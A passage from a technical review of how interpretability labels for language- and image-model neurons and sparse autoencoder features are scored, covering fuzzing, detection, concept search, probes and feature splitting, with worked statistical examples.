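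The two tasks catch different mistakes. For example, a feature that fires on "the" only in legal documents might be labeled "the word 'the'". This label would score high on fuzzing, because it correctly distinguishes marked instances of "the" from other marked words. It would be useless for detection, because almost every passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tasks.

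To compare ways of writing labels, they tested each feature on 100 passages where it fired, ten from each level of strength, and 100 where it did not. A sample like this gives good estimates of two quantities:

P(label fits | unit fires) and P(label fits | unit silent)

The first is precision. But neither is recall, which also depends on q, the share of all passages on which the unit fires:

recall = q × P(fits | fires) / [q × P(fits | fires) + (1 − q) × P(fits | silent)]

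Suppose a label fits 90 per cent of the passages where a unit fires and 1 per cent of those where it is silent. On the balanced sample, the label's average accuracy across the two groups is 94.5 per cent. But if the unit fires on only one passage in 10,000, then in a million passages the label fits 90 of the 100 where the unit fires and 9,999 of the rest. The unit therefore fires on only 90 of the 10,089 passages that fit the label, a recall of 0.9 per cent. Balancing a sample by firing hides this low recall, much as balancing by concept distorted precision in the last section.

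The best remedy is to collect or write texts that fit the label and record whether the unit fires. The table compares this method with the others.

| Method | Texts | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | The unit's strongest firings | Precision among strong firings |
| Rubric | About 1,000 firings of all strengths | Precision at each strength, in four grades |
| Simulation | Five passages with strong firings, five random | Correlation, driven mostly by precision among strong firings |
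| Detection | Passages where the unit fires and passages where it doesn't | P(fits given fires) and P(fits given silent), for whole passages |
| Fuzzing | Passages with marked tokens | The same two quantities, for the marked tokens |
| Texts chosen by label | Texts that fit the label | Recall |

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Because the human task resembled Templeton's rubric, these correlations are mainly evidence that the automatic scores track precision.

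A unit with a low score can still have a clear meaning. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model write words associated with reputation, although no simple description covered the texts that activated it. Its detection score was a mediocre 0.6. They suggest labelling such features by their effect on the model's output, and testing whether the label predicts what happens when a researcher turns the feature up.

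### Scoring units without labels

A label may score badly because the unit is hard to interpret or because the model that wrote the label described it poorly. To separate these causes, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the label in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They show a judge five passages. A feature fires at similar strength on four of them but not on the other, which activates a different feature. The judge has to find the odd one out, so guessing gives 20 per cent accuracy.

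The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and were right 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent of the time on the strongest firings. Their accuracy was above 80 per cent for a third of the features but below 30 per cent for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can plausibly replace the human judge. A version that needs less compute, which measured whether the passages had similar numerical representations in a small language model, had a much lower correlation with the human scores, at 0.48.

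This test measures whether the passages a feature fires on are alike, but not whether the feature fires on all similar passages. A feature that fired on only one in ten weapon instructions could score 100 per cent, because a passage about something else is easy to pick out from four weapon instructions.

### Labels that scored well and were wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 neuron labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 OpenAI had published with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 produce 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those strings fitted the label.

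The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the examples that fitted their labels (recall), and 50 per cent of their firings were on examples that fitted (precision). The paper uses these two terms the other way round. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with neurons at random. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

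Huang and colleagues attribute the high simulation scores to the small random sample. If a label is wrong only on text found in one passage in 1,000, the five random passages have about a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing the error.

OpenAI had claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues counted any positive value as firing, so weak firings probably explain some of the low precision. They can't explain the low recall, because counting them makes it easier for a neuron to respond to every example. The study also concerned neurons, which are more often polysemantic than autoencoder features.

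Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to features. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model writes five texts that should activate a feature according to its label and five that should not. The score compares the feature's average peak activation on the two sets, so it depends on how varied the texts are. If the model writes only textbook examples of a concept, the test won't show whether the feature fails to respond to unusual ones.

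Gao and colleagues took a different approach to labels that are too broad, such as the "stop" label mentioned earlier. They expected such errors to get worse as larger autoencoders produced more specific features, and checking every use of a word with GPT-4 was too expensive. They therefore tried using short word patterns called n-grams as labels, which a simple program could check. The method cuts a text that activates the feature down to the shortest ending that still activates it, then replaces any word that makes no difference with a wildcard. It used up to 16 activations to build each label and another 16 to test how many the label covered. Searching a large body of text for places where the pattern occurs but the feature doesn't activate also takes little compute. Features from autoencoders with large dictionaries and few active features per token were the easiest to describe this way.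 But an n-gram can't describe an idea such as deception, which can be expressed in almost any words.

### Clues in the test passages

A scorer may also get the right answer without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests of 500 features stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models. The site had cut most of the activating passages so that the strongest token was exactly in the middle. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

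Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the site's code. If the marks in the negative examples were placed randomly, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would not be statistically significant. There is also no evidence that the language models used the mark's position. In the few cases where the position pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely chose that answer. A score of 0.838 on this test is weak evidence for a label, because one can score as well without the label.

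To address this, Chen cuts passages at random positions and compares each score with the score for shuffled labels. On 49 features tested this way, a commercial scoring model reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore contain information about when the features fire, though considerably less than the original scores suggest.

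Scores for individual features are also hard to reproduce. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means the scores are perfectly repeatable, and they consider values below 0.5 poor. The table gives results for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, in that order.

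| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the scores depend on the label's meaning. But drawing a new random sample of examples changed the ranking of features almost completely. For both methods, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Rankings can reasonably vary between sources of text, since a feature for legal language may rarely activate on computer code, but that doesn't explain differences between two samples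 from the same source.

Average scores were steadier than scores for individual features, so they are safer for describing a whole dictionary than for deciding whether to trust one label. Even for averages, the pipeline choices together affected scores more than the type or size of autoencoder did. The researchers propose that anyone comparing autoencoders first run a stability check and report the pipeline details. Chen's results were somewhat more encouraging. One scorer's rankings of 49 features on two quite different sets of passages had a correlation of 0.73.

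### Good scores on untrained networks

Even a label that passes every test and accurately predicts when a feature fires may reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on versions of the same models that had learned nothing, because their weights had been replaced with random numbers.

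The researchers labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared. Scores there fell to about chance, which shows that the test could detect the absence of any pattern.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. An autoencoder can then find a feature that fires on one word, and a label naming that word will be correct. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

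Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline and adding measures of abstractness. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models. The scores of random and trained networks also don't always overlap. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. The score in *Network Dissection* did pass a related control. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer at random, which preserves all the information in it, its units together matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts.

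An auditor needs to know whether a feature responds to a word or an idea. Even in an untrained network, a feature that fires on the word "explosive" could have an accurate label and an excellent score. But it would fire on "explosive growth" and miss bomb-making instructions that avoid the word.

### Failures that appear only when features are compared

All the methods so far test one unit at a time, but an auditor also needs to know how a unit relates to its neighbours. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They found features and used them to change the model's output, but they also saw features fire in unexpected ways and had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart. They argue that labels written from activating passages could hide both problems.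 Anthropic had warned that its features were not completely monosemantic and that some unrelated meanings might be hidden in weak activations. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude, so applying their findings to it means assuming that different models learn broadly similar features.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding such problems and had three interpretability researchers use it on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. The tool picks out pairs of features with similar directions and shows their activating passages together. In one pair, the first feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second fired only on "state". Each had an accurate label, but the first seemed to cover every word with the prefix except "state", which the second feature covered instead.

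Detection probably wouldn't reveal this gap, because few randomly chosen passages on which the "sta" feature doesn't fire will contain "state". A better test would include passages on which similar features fire. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-firing passages needs more work.

The three researchers put 57, 18 and 42 features into the category of arbitrary splits. These numbers are small, but the tool examined only pairs above a similarity threshold, and a classifier trained on the researchers' decisions sorted most of them. Features with no coherent pattern were much more common. In a reference set of 233 features, a rule based on scores alone classified 58 per cent of the incoherent ones as well-explained. The rule's default cut-off was an average score of 0.35, below the chance level of 0.5, so a stricter rule might have accepted fewer.

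Human judgment also had limits. Kim and colleagues compared the final categories with those chosen by a co-author, who had more time and help from a language model. They averaged F1 scores over the five categories, so rare categories counted as much as common ones. Each researcher's results, including the classifier's decisions, scored between 0.37 and 0.41, barely better than the rule based on scores, which got 0.36. On the features they had examined themselves, the researchers scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and most of the loss came from extending their decisions to features that nobody had looked at.

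## Starting from a concept: how its representation is found and scored

An auditor who already knows what to look for doesn't need a label for every feature. The auditor can search for the concept directly, in five steps:

1. Specify the concept precisely enough that two people would usually mark the same texts. For weapon instructions, they would have to agree on whether a news report that lists a bomb's ingredients counts.
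2. Collect positives, which contain the concept, and matched negatives, which resemble the positives but lack it.
3. Search the units for the one, or the few, that best distinguish positives from negatives.
4. Score the winner on fresh texts that played no part in the search.
5. Intervene. Change the concept in the input and see whether the unit responds, or change the unit and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

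The choice of negative examples can decide the result. Suppose a unit fires on all 100 weapon instructions and on all other texts about chemistry. Its precision is 99 per cent when the negatives are 100 random web pages, one of which is about chemistry, but 50 per cent when they are 100 harmless chemistry texts.

### Early searches in image classifiers

*Network Dissection* gave each unit of an image classifier its best label from a fixed list. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the same annotated images to find the best filter (a unit that outputs one number per image location) for each of 682 concepts. They chose the filter with the highest IoU on one set of images, then reported its IoU on a separate set. *Network Dissection* had not separated the images used for selection from those used for scoring.

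They also trained a weighted sum of all the filters in a layer for each concept, much like a linear probe. On average the sum did better than the best single filter, and for some colours up to four times better. To see how many filters a concept needed, they kept only those with the largest weights and retrained. In classifying whether an image contained the concept, performance levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. A search for a single unit can therefore find only a poor match even when the layer as a whole represents the concept well.

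*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) removed the need for the fixed list of concepts. In its method, TCAV, the user defines a concept by supplying examples, in some experiments only 30 pictures from a search engine. The concept's direction, v, comes from a linear probe trained to tell these pictures from random ones.

TCAV then tests whether the model's answers depend on that direction. If h(x) is the model's score for "zebra" given activations x, and v is the direction for "striped", the sensitivity is

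S(x) = limit of [h(x + εv) − h(x)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero

A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

A set of pictures with nothing in common also produces a direction, and that direction also gets a score. The researchers therefore retrained the probe many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as negatives, and used a t-test to check whether the scores differed reliably from 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that this test had a false positive rate of 100 per cent on the concepts it examined. It replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels for which pictures contain the concept, retrains the probe, and checks whether the real labels give a clearly higher score than the shuffled ones. With the permutation test,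 the false positive rate fell to zero.

The direction can also vary with the random negatives the researcher draws and with chance in the probe's training, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out. *α-TCAV* (2026) adds that the score can have a large variance because it counts only the sign of S, so a tiny change in direction can flip the sign for a picture with a sensitivity near zero.

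### Contrastive pairs

The sentences in a contrastive pair are meant to differ only in whether they involve the concept, whereas random negatives differ from the positives in many other ways too. In August 2024, Anthropic described an evaluation that used such pairs for about 100 concepts, including photosynthesis, the number 7, anthrax, and one person deceiving another. For each concept, a language model wrote one sentence that involved it and a second that did not but was otherwise as similar as possible. Features that fired on only one of the two sentences became candidates for representing the concept.

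Even a close pair leaves several candidates. Take this one, made up for the concept of deception:

- "She told him the shop was closed, though she knew it was open."
- "She told him the shop was closed, as she knew it was."

A feature that fires only on the first sentence may represent deception, but it may also represent contrast, the word "though" or the word "open". More pairs with different wording would rule out most of the wrong candidates.

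Anthropic's researchers often found that a candidate feature's behaviour didn't fit their interpretation of it. A "flower" feature might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. To measure this, they showed Claude a set of texts that activated a feature, followed by two sentences, and asked which of the two had also activated it. Guessing would be right half the time. They also calculated a version of the score that gave strong activations more weight.

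This evaluation starts its search from a concept, but it then tests whether a feature's known firings predict a new one, as in feature-first evaluation. The feature for "though" could pass easily without having anything to do with deception. Anthropic used the test to compare autoencoder designs, and that comparison doesn't depend on whether a feature matches the original concept. The newer designs beat the standard one, but the test couldn't distinguish the newer designs from each other.

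### Searching a marked collection

With hundreds or thousands of marked texts, a researcher can score every unit. The simplest rule, picking the unit with the highest F1, requires a threshold for firing. Gao and colleagues avoided the threshold by fitting a tiny probe to each feature separately. If zᵢ is the feature's value before the autoencoder sets small values to zero, the probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

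p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wzᵢ + b))

They chose w and b to minimise the average loss, which is −log p for a text with the concept and −log(1 − p) for a text without it. They then picked the feature with the lowest loss. On a balanced collection, a feature that is uninformative about the concept has a loss of 0.69, because its loss is lowest when every text gets a probability of one half. A feature that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time would have a loss of 0.11.

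Gao and colleagues ran this search on 61 sets of labeled texts, for concepts such as sentiment and the language of a text. The best features did substantially better than the best single entries of the residual stream. In autoencoders for GPT-4, the scores also improved throughout training, although the training never used the labels. Gao and colleagues say a major limitation is that the researcher has to assume which concepts a good autoencoder should contain.

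Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made a similar search part of a standard set of tests and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders. Their method, k-sparse probing, allows a concept more than one feature. It works like this:

1. Average each feature's value over the positives and over the negatives.
2. Keep the k features with the largest difference between the two averages.
3. Train a linear probe on those k features alone.
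4. Report the probe's accuracy on texts that it has not seen.

They used 35 yes-or-no tasks, each with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and set k to 1, 2 or 5. The concepts included professions in biographies, product categories in reviews, news topics, human languages and programming languages. For the programming languages, they dropped the first 150 characters of every file, which they call a crude attempt to avoid licence headers. Otherwise, the top-scoring feature might recognise a licence.

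A probe on k entries of the residual stream reached an accuracy of 0.65, and every autoencoder clearly beat it. But their scores fell within a narrow range, so the test did little to distinguish between designs or dictionary sizes. The concepts were also common, each appearing in at least a fifth of the texts. For a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 texts, a feature that did well on this test could still produce mostly false alarms.

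### How a large search finds matches by luck

The earlier example of random units used 100 snippets and at most a thousand units. With fewer texts and more units, luck does far more. Suppose an auditor has only 20 texts, half of which contain a concept, and searches 100,000 units. Each unit fires on any given text with a probability of one half, whatever the text is about. There are 2²⁰ equally likely patterns of firing and silence. One of them agrees with all 20 marks, 20 disagree with a single mark, and 190 disagree with two. The chance that a particular unit agrees with at least 18 marks is therefore

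(1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

That probability is tiny for one unit, but among 100,000 units the auditor would find about 20 meaningless ones that looked at least 90 per cent accurate.

Autoencoder features fire much less often than this. If each unit fires at random on 5 per cent of texts, almost none will agree with 18 marks, but about 690 will fire on three or more of the ten positives and on none of the negatives. Each will have perfect precision and an F1 of at least 0.46.

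Fresh data removes this kind of luck. On 20 new texts, each of the 20 lucky units from the first example will agree with 10 marks on average, and the chance that any of them reaches 18 again is about 0.4 per cent. But the auditor has to choose one unit before looking at the new texts, because testing all 20 and reporting the best result would be another, smaller search.

Using more texts also reduces the expected number of lucky units. With 40 texts and the same standard of 90 per cent, it drops from 20 to 0.01. This number grows in proportion to the number of units searched but falls roughly exponentially with the number of texts, so an auditor who moves to a dictionary ten times as large needs only a few more texts to keep it as low.

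A unit can pass a test on new texts from the same source by responding to an incidental property that the positive examples share. If all the positive examples come from one web forum, a unit that responds to the forum's formatting will also pass when tested on new texts from that forum.

Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder, whose units are random directions in the real model's activations. This baseline includes both luck and any real match between a random direction and the concept, so only the score above it can count in favour of the training. Shuffling the marks, as in the permutation test for TCAV, measures luck alone because it breaks any real connection between texts and marks.

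### Matching a concept to several units

The best single unit may match a concept poorly because the concept is spread over several units. A striped belly, for example, might activate one unit for stripes and another for bellies. Klotz and colleagues, who matched image features to bird attributes, therefore developed an algorithm that builds a small group of units for each concept. The group counts as firing when any member fires.

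Taking the units with the highest individual scores doesn't work well, because they tend to fire on the same images. The algorithm, called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, instead repeats these steps:

1. Find the unit that best matches the positives not yet covered.
2. Add it to the group provisionally, and mark the positives on which it fires as covered.
3. Compute the F1 of the whole group against all the positives. If F1 has not risen, discard the new unit and stop.

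The first step uses a variant of F1 that favours precision, called F0.5:

F0.5 = 1.25 × PR / (0.25 × P + R)

A unit in a group can afford low recall, since other units may cover what it misses, but nothing can cancel its false alarms.

Suppose there are ten images and the first six show a striped belly. The table gives the F0.5 of three units in each round, measured against the images not yet covered.

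| Unit | Fires on images | Round 1: images 1–6 uncovered | Round 2: images 4–6 uncovered | Round 3: image 6 uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–9 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| B | 1–3 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4, 5, 10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |

In round 1, the algorithm selects B, which gives the group an F1 of 0.67. In round 2, it adds C, and F1 rises to 0.83, with one image missed and one false alarm. In round 3, it tries A, but the group would then fire on all ten images and F1 would fall to 0.75, so it discards A and returns B and C.

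If the first step had used ordinary F1, the algorithm would have started with A, which has the highest F1 of the three, 0.80. A covers all six positives, so the search would have ended there with nothing left to match. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data. Selecting by F1 started quickly but tended to stall, while favouring precision required larger groups but usually ended with higher scores. They recommend F0.5 and at most three units per group.

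MATCHScore is the average F1 of these groups over all the concepts. The groups did better than single units for every type of autoencoder tested. They also did much better than units chosen by their individual F1. For one autoencoder with 2,048 features, ten units chosen that way scored 0.16, compared with 0.40 for the algorithm's groups.

### Testing the match on edited images

A feature may match a concept well only because it responds to things that often appear with that concept. For the concept "sports ball", Klotz and colleagues found a feature whose four most strongly activating images all had to do with tennis, although one showed no ball and was not marked as containing one. To separate a concept from the things that usually appear with it, they used an image-editing model to create pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, the model changed one attribute of a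 bird, such as giving it a spotted breast instead of a plain one. In 2,534 pairs, it removed an object from a photograph of an everyday scene.

For each pair, the researchers note whether the concept's group of units switches on, switches off or stays as it was, and score this as 1, −1 or 0. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = (average for the added attribute) − (average for the removed attribute)

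Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, an edit replaces a plain breast with a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, for an average of 0.35. The "plain" group switches on in 10 and off in 30, for an average of −0.20. The TAPAScore is the first average minus the second, 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55, out of a maximum of 2. When an edit only removes an object, the first term is zero and the maximum is 1.

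The pairs are not perfect. People checked every scene that the researchers kept, and rejected 36 per cent of the edits that had passed an automatic check. They inspected bird pictures only when the automatic check had flagged them, and a later sample suggested that about 10 per cent of the unflagged pairs were faulty. Edits also changed the groups for attributes they should have left alone, in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but unwarranted changes in one case in five would be a nuisance in an audit.

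They trained four types of autoencoder on the image model CLIP, with dictionaries of between 128 and 4,096 features. The two types not yet described are BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input, and Matryoshka, which learns a series of dictionaries, each nested inside the next. The match scores below have the untrained baseline subtracted.

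| Autoencoder | Match score, birds | TAPAScore, birds | TAPAScore, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 features | Follows the match score | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match score | Peaks at 2,048, but lower overall than the others |
| Top-k | Rises to 2,048, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Highest at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

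A larger dictionary could thus match the marks better but respond worse when the concept changed. Across all the autoencoders, the groups' match scores and TAPAScores were correlated for birds but almost unrelated for scenes. The falls were smaller with a second image model, DINOv2, so they depend partly on the model under study. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries, but their largest had only 4,096 features, and a medium size may be quite different for a language model whose dictionary has millions.

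They also checked whether each score could distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one and from random activations. MATCHScore dropped clearly in both comparisons, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three scores from earlier work did worse:

- The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are, hardly changed.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which uses a trained predictor to relate features to concepts, hardly changed for birds but did drop for scenes.
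- CKNNA, which measures whether images that were neighbours before encoding remain neighbours afterwards, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

The comparison is a little unfair to the MonoSemanticity score and the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which were not designed to rate a whole autoencoder, but it shows the danger of using them that way. The experiments with random networks showed that label scores for language models have the same weakness.

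Finally, the researchers trained a linear probe for each concept on the original activations to estimate the best achievable score. For bird attributes, every autoencoder scored well below the probes. Much of the information about these attributes was therefore in the activations but not in any small group of features.

Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the image labels. Three of the four strongest images in the group found for orange upper parts showed birds that were orange underneath, and an image that the striped-breast group had correctly picked out was mislabelled. For purple underparts, none of the four strongest images showed the attribute, probably because too few birds in the training pictures had it for the autoencoder to learn a feature. This is more worrying than a labelling error for anyone looking for rare hazards.

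### Searching from a plain-language request

All these methods require someone to collect examples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses language models for much of that work. A user of its system, InterpAgent, can ask for features related to Spanish, for example, without knowing where to look.

The system's search component, FeatureFinder, runs sets of prompts through the model and groups them by the similarity of their activations. It then tests whether each feature has higher values in one group than in the rest, correcting for the number of features tested. It discards features whose difference is statistically reliable but small, and a language model screens the remaining features for relevance.

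The screening removes nearly all candidates. In Gemma 2 2B, 6 of the 3,394 candidates for Arabic and Hebrew survived. Across five language families, between 0.2 and 4.0 per cent of candidates survived. A statistical difference between two groups of prompts is evidently easy to find, and most of the selection depends on the language model's judgment. For harmful prompts, the system kept no features in the first layer it searched, one in layer 8 and three in layer 11. All the surviving features were more active on prompts from their category than on random ones, but random prompts are weak negatives, since a feature for urgent requests might pass the same test.

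The second part, FeatureExplainer, refines a feature's label. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature according to the current label and 12 matched prompts that shouldn't, runs them, and revises the label in response to the failures. It ranks the competing labels using seven scores, including detection and fuzzing. In one case, the first label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while the refined label identified informal French, which the first had missed.

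Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a refined label came out on top:

| Language model | Features | First label ranked best | A refined label ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that refinement consistently beats a single attempt, but the figures don't support this. The first label was compared with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, one of the refined labels would come first 80 per cent of the time, which is about what happened with Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, the first label came first more often than the label from any single later round. Picking the best of several labels creates the same selection effect as searching over units. A fairer test would compare the first label with the final one on new prompts.

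The search also works on neurons. In a small model trained on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, the search found neurons for all 16 kinds of syntax in the test. Researchers had previously traced four neurons in this model by hand, and FeatureFinder recovered two. One of the others responds to both single and double quotation marks, so its activations couldn't distinguish the categories that the search compared. FeatureExplainer labelled 14 of the neurons and tested the labels on new prompts, where they predicted the activations correctly 75 per cent of the time on average.

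### Whether the model uses what the search finds

A unit can track a concept on new data without affecting the model's behavior. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants an alert when the concept appears, but it does matter for any claim about why the model gave an answer or what removing the unit would do.

With a trained probe, there is the further possibility that the probe did the work itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that learns to answer "verb" whenever it meets the word "walk", without detecting anything about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every distinct word a random tag, kept the tag the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict it. They then defined

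selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95 per cent on real parts of speech and 90 per cent on random tags has a selectivity of 5 points, so its high accuracy may come mostly from memorisation. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that reached similar accuracy on parts of speech.

Selectivity assumes that the activations hold no information about the random tags, but they usually contain the word's identity, which is enough to determine its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that scored 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74 per cent on random tags. This made it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other experiments had favoured it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises another objection, that control tasks are unlike language.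 "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but even a high score doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change something inside the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much removing that property affected the predictions. An auditor therefore can't use probe accuracy to rank concepts by their influence on a model.

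*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested autoencoder features by comparing them with directions built from known concepts. Its test task is one where earlier research had traced how the language model GPT-2 Small arrives at its answer. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

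The researchers computed a direction for each value of each attribute by simple averaging:

u(recipient = Mary) = average activation when the recipient is Mary − average over all prompts

To make the model treat Anna as the recipient, they subtracted the direction for Mary from the activation and added the one for Anna. For comparison, they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that was about Anna. The two interventions led to the same predicted word more than 80 per cent of the time for every attribute. Plain averaging works here because the attributes vary independently. If Mary usually came first in the prompts, her direction would include some of the information about word order. The researchers recommend regression for such cases.

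Autoencoder features gave less control. With an autoencoder trained on prompts for this task, changing up to six features could alter the word order and, to a small extent, the recipient. With one trained on general web text, noticeable control often required changing 32 features or more. The web-text autoencoder did no better than a task-specific autoencoder with random decoder directions. Yet many of the web-text autoencoder's features matched names or positions with a high F1, so a feature can detect a concept well but give little control over it. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, and better ones might narrow the gap.

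SAEBench also contains tests that edit features. In one, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the probe learns gender as well as profession. They then set the features most related to gender to zero. If the autoencoder separates the two concepts, the probe should classify professions more accurately on a balanced set after the edit. Another test, RAVEL, tries to edit features so that a model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

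On these autoencoders, the two directions of evaluation gave opposite results as dictionary size increased. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the scores of automatically written labels generally rose. Scores on the gender test fell for most designs, even after the researchers accounted for setting a smaller share of the larger dictionaries to zero. Matryoshka autoencoders were the main exception. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide a concept among so many narrow features that removing a few leaves much of it in place.

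## When a concept has no single unit, or none at all

Even if a feature fires only on text that fits its label, it can miss most of the text that does. An autoencoder's training doesn't discourage this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and a feature can stay at zero wherever other features are enough to reconstruct the input. Someone who writes the label by looking only at text where the feature fires won't see these misses.

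An auditor's options for handling the missed text depend on why the feature missed it. Narrower features may cover that text. The concept may have been too weak or too rare for the autoencoder to learn properly, or the autoencoder may be unable to isolate the concept at all.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting divides one concept among several narrower features. Researchers usually notice it when they compare dictionaries of different sizes. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. If the eleven divided all mentions of the city equally, each would have a recall of about 9 per cent for "San Francisco", however precise it was. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that the parts tend not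 to overlap because the pressure for sparsity discourages several features from activating on the same input.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letter of a word, a concept that can always be checked. They used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. In one autoencoder, "starts with L" was split into two features, one for lower-case and one for capital L. To detect splits automatically, they trained a probe on the best k features for a letter, increased k by one at a time, and counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03. They don't consider splits like this a serious problem, because both features are easy to find.

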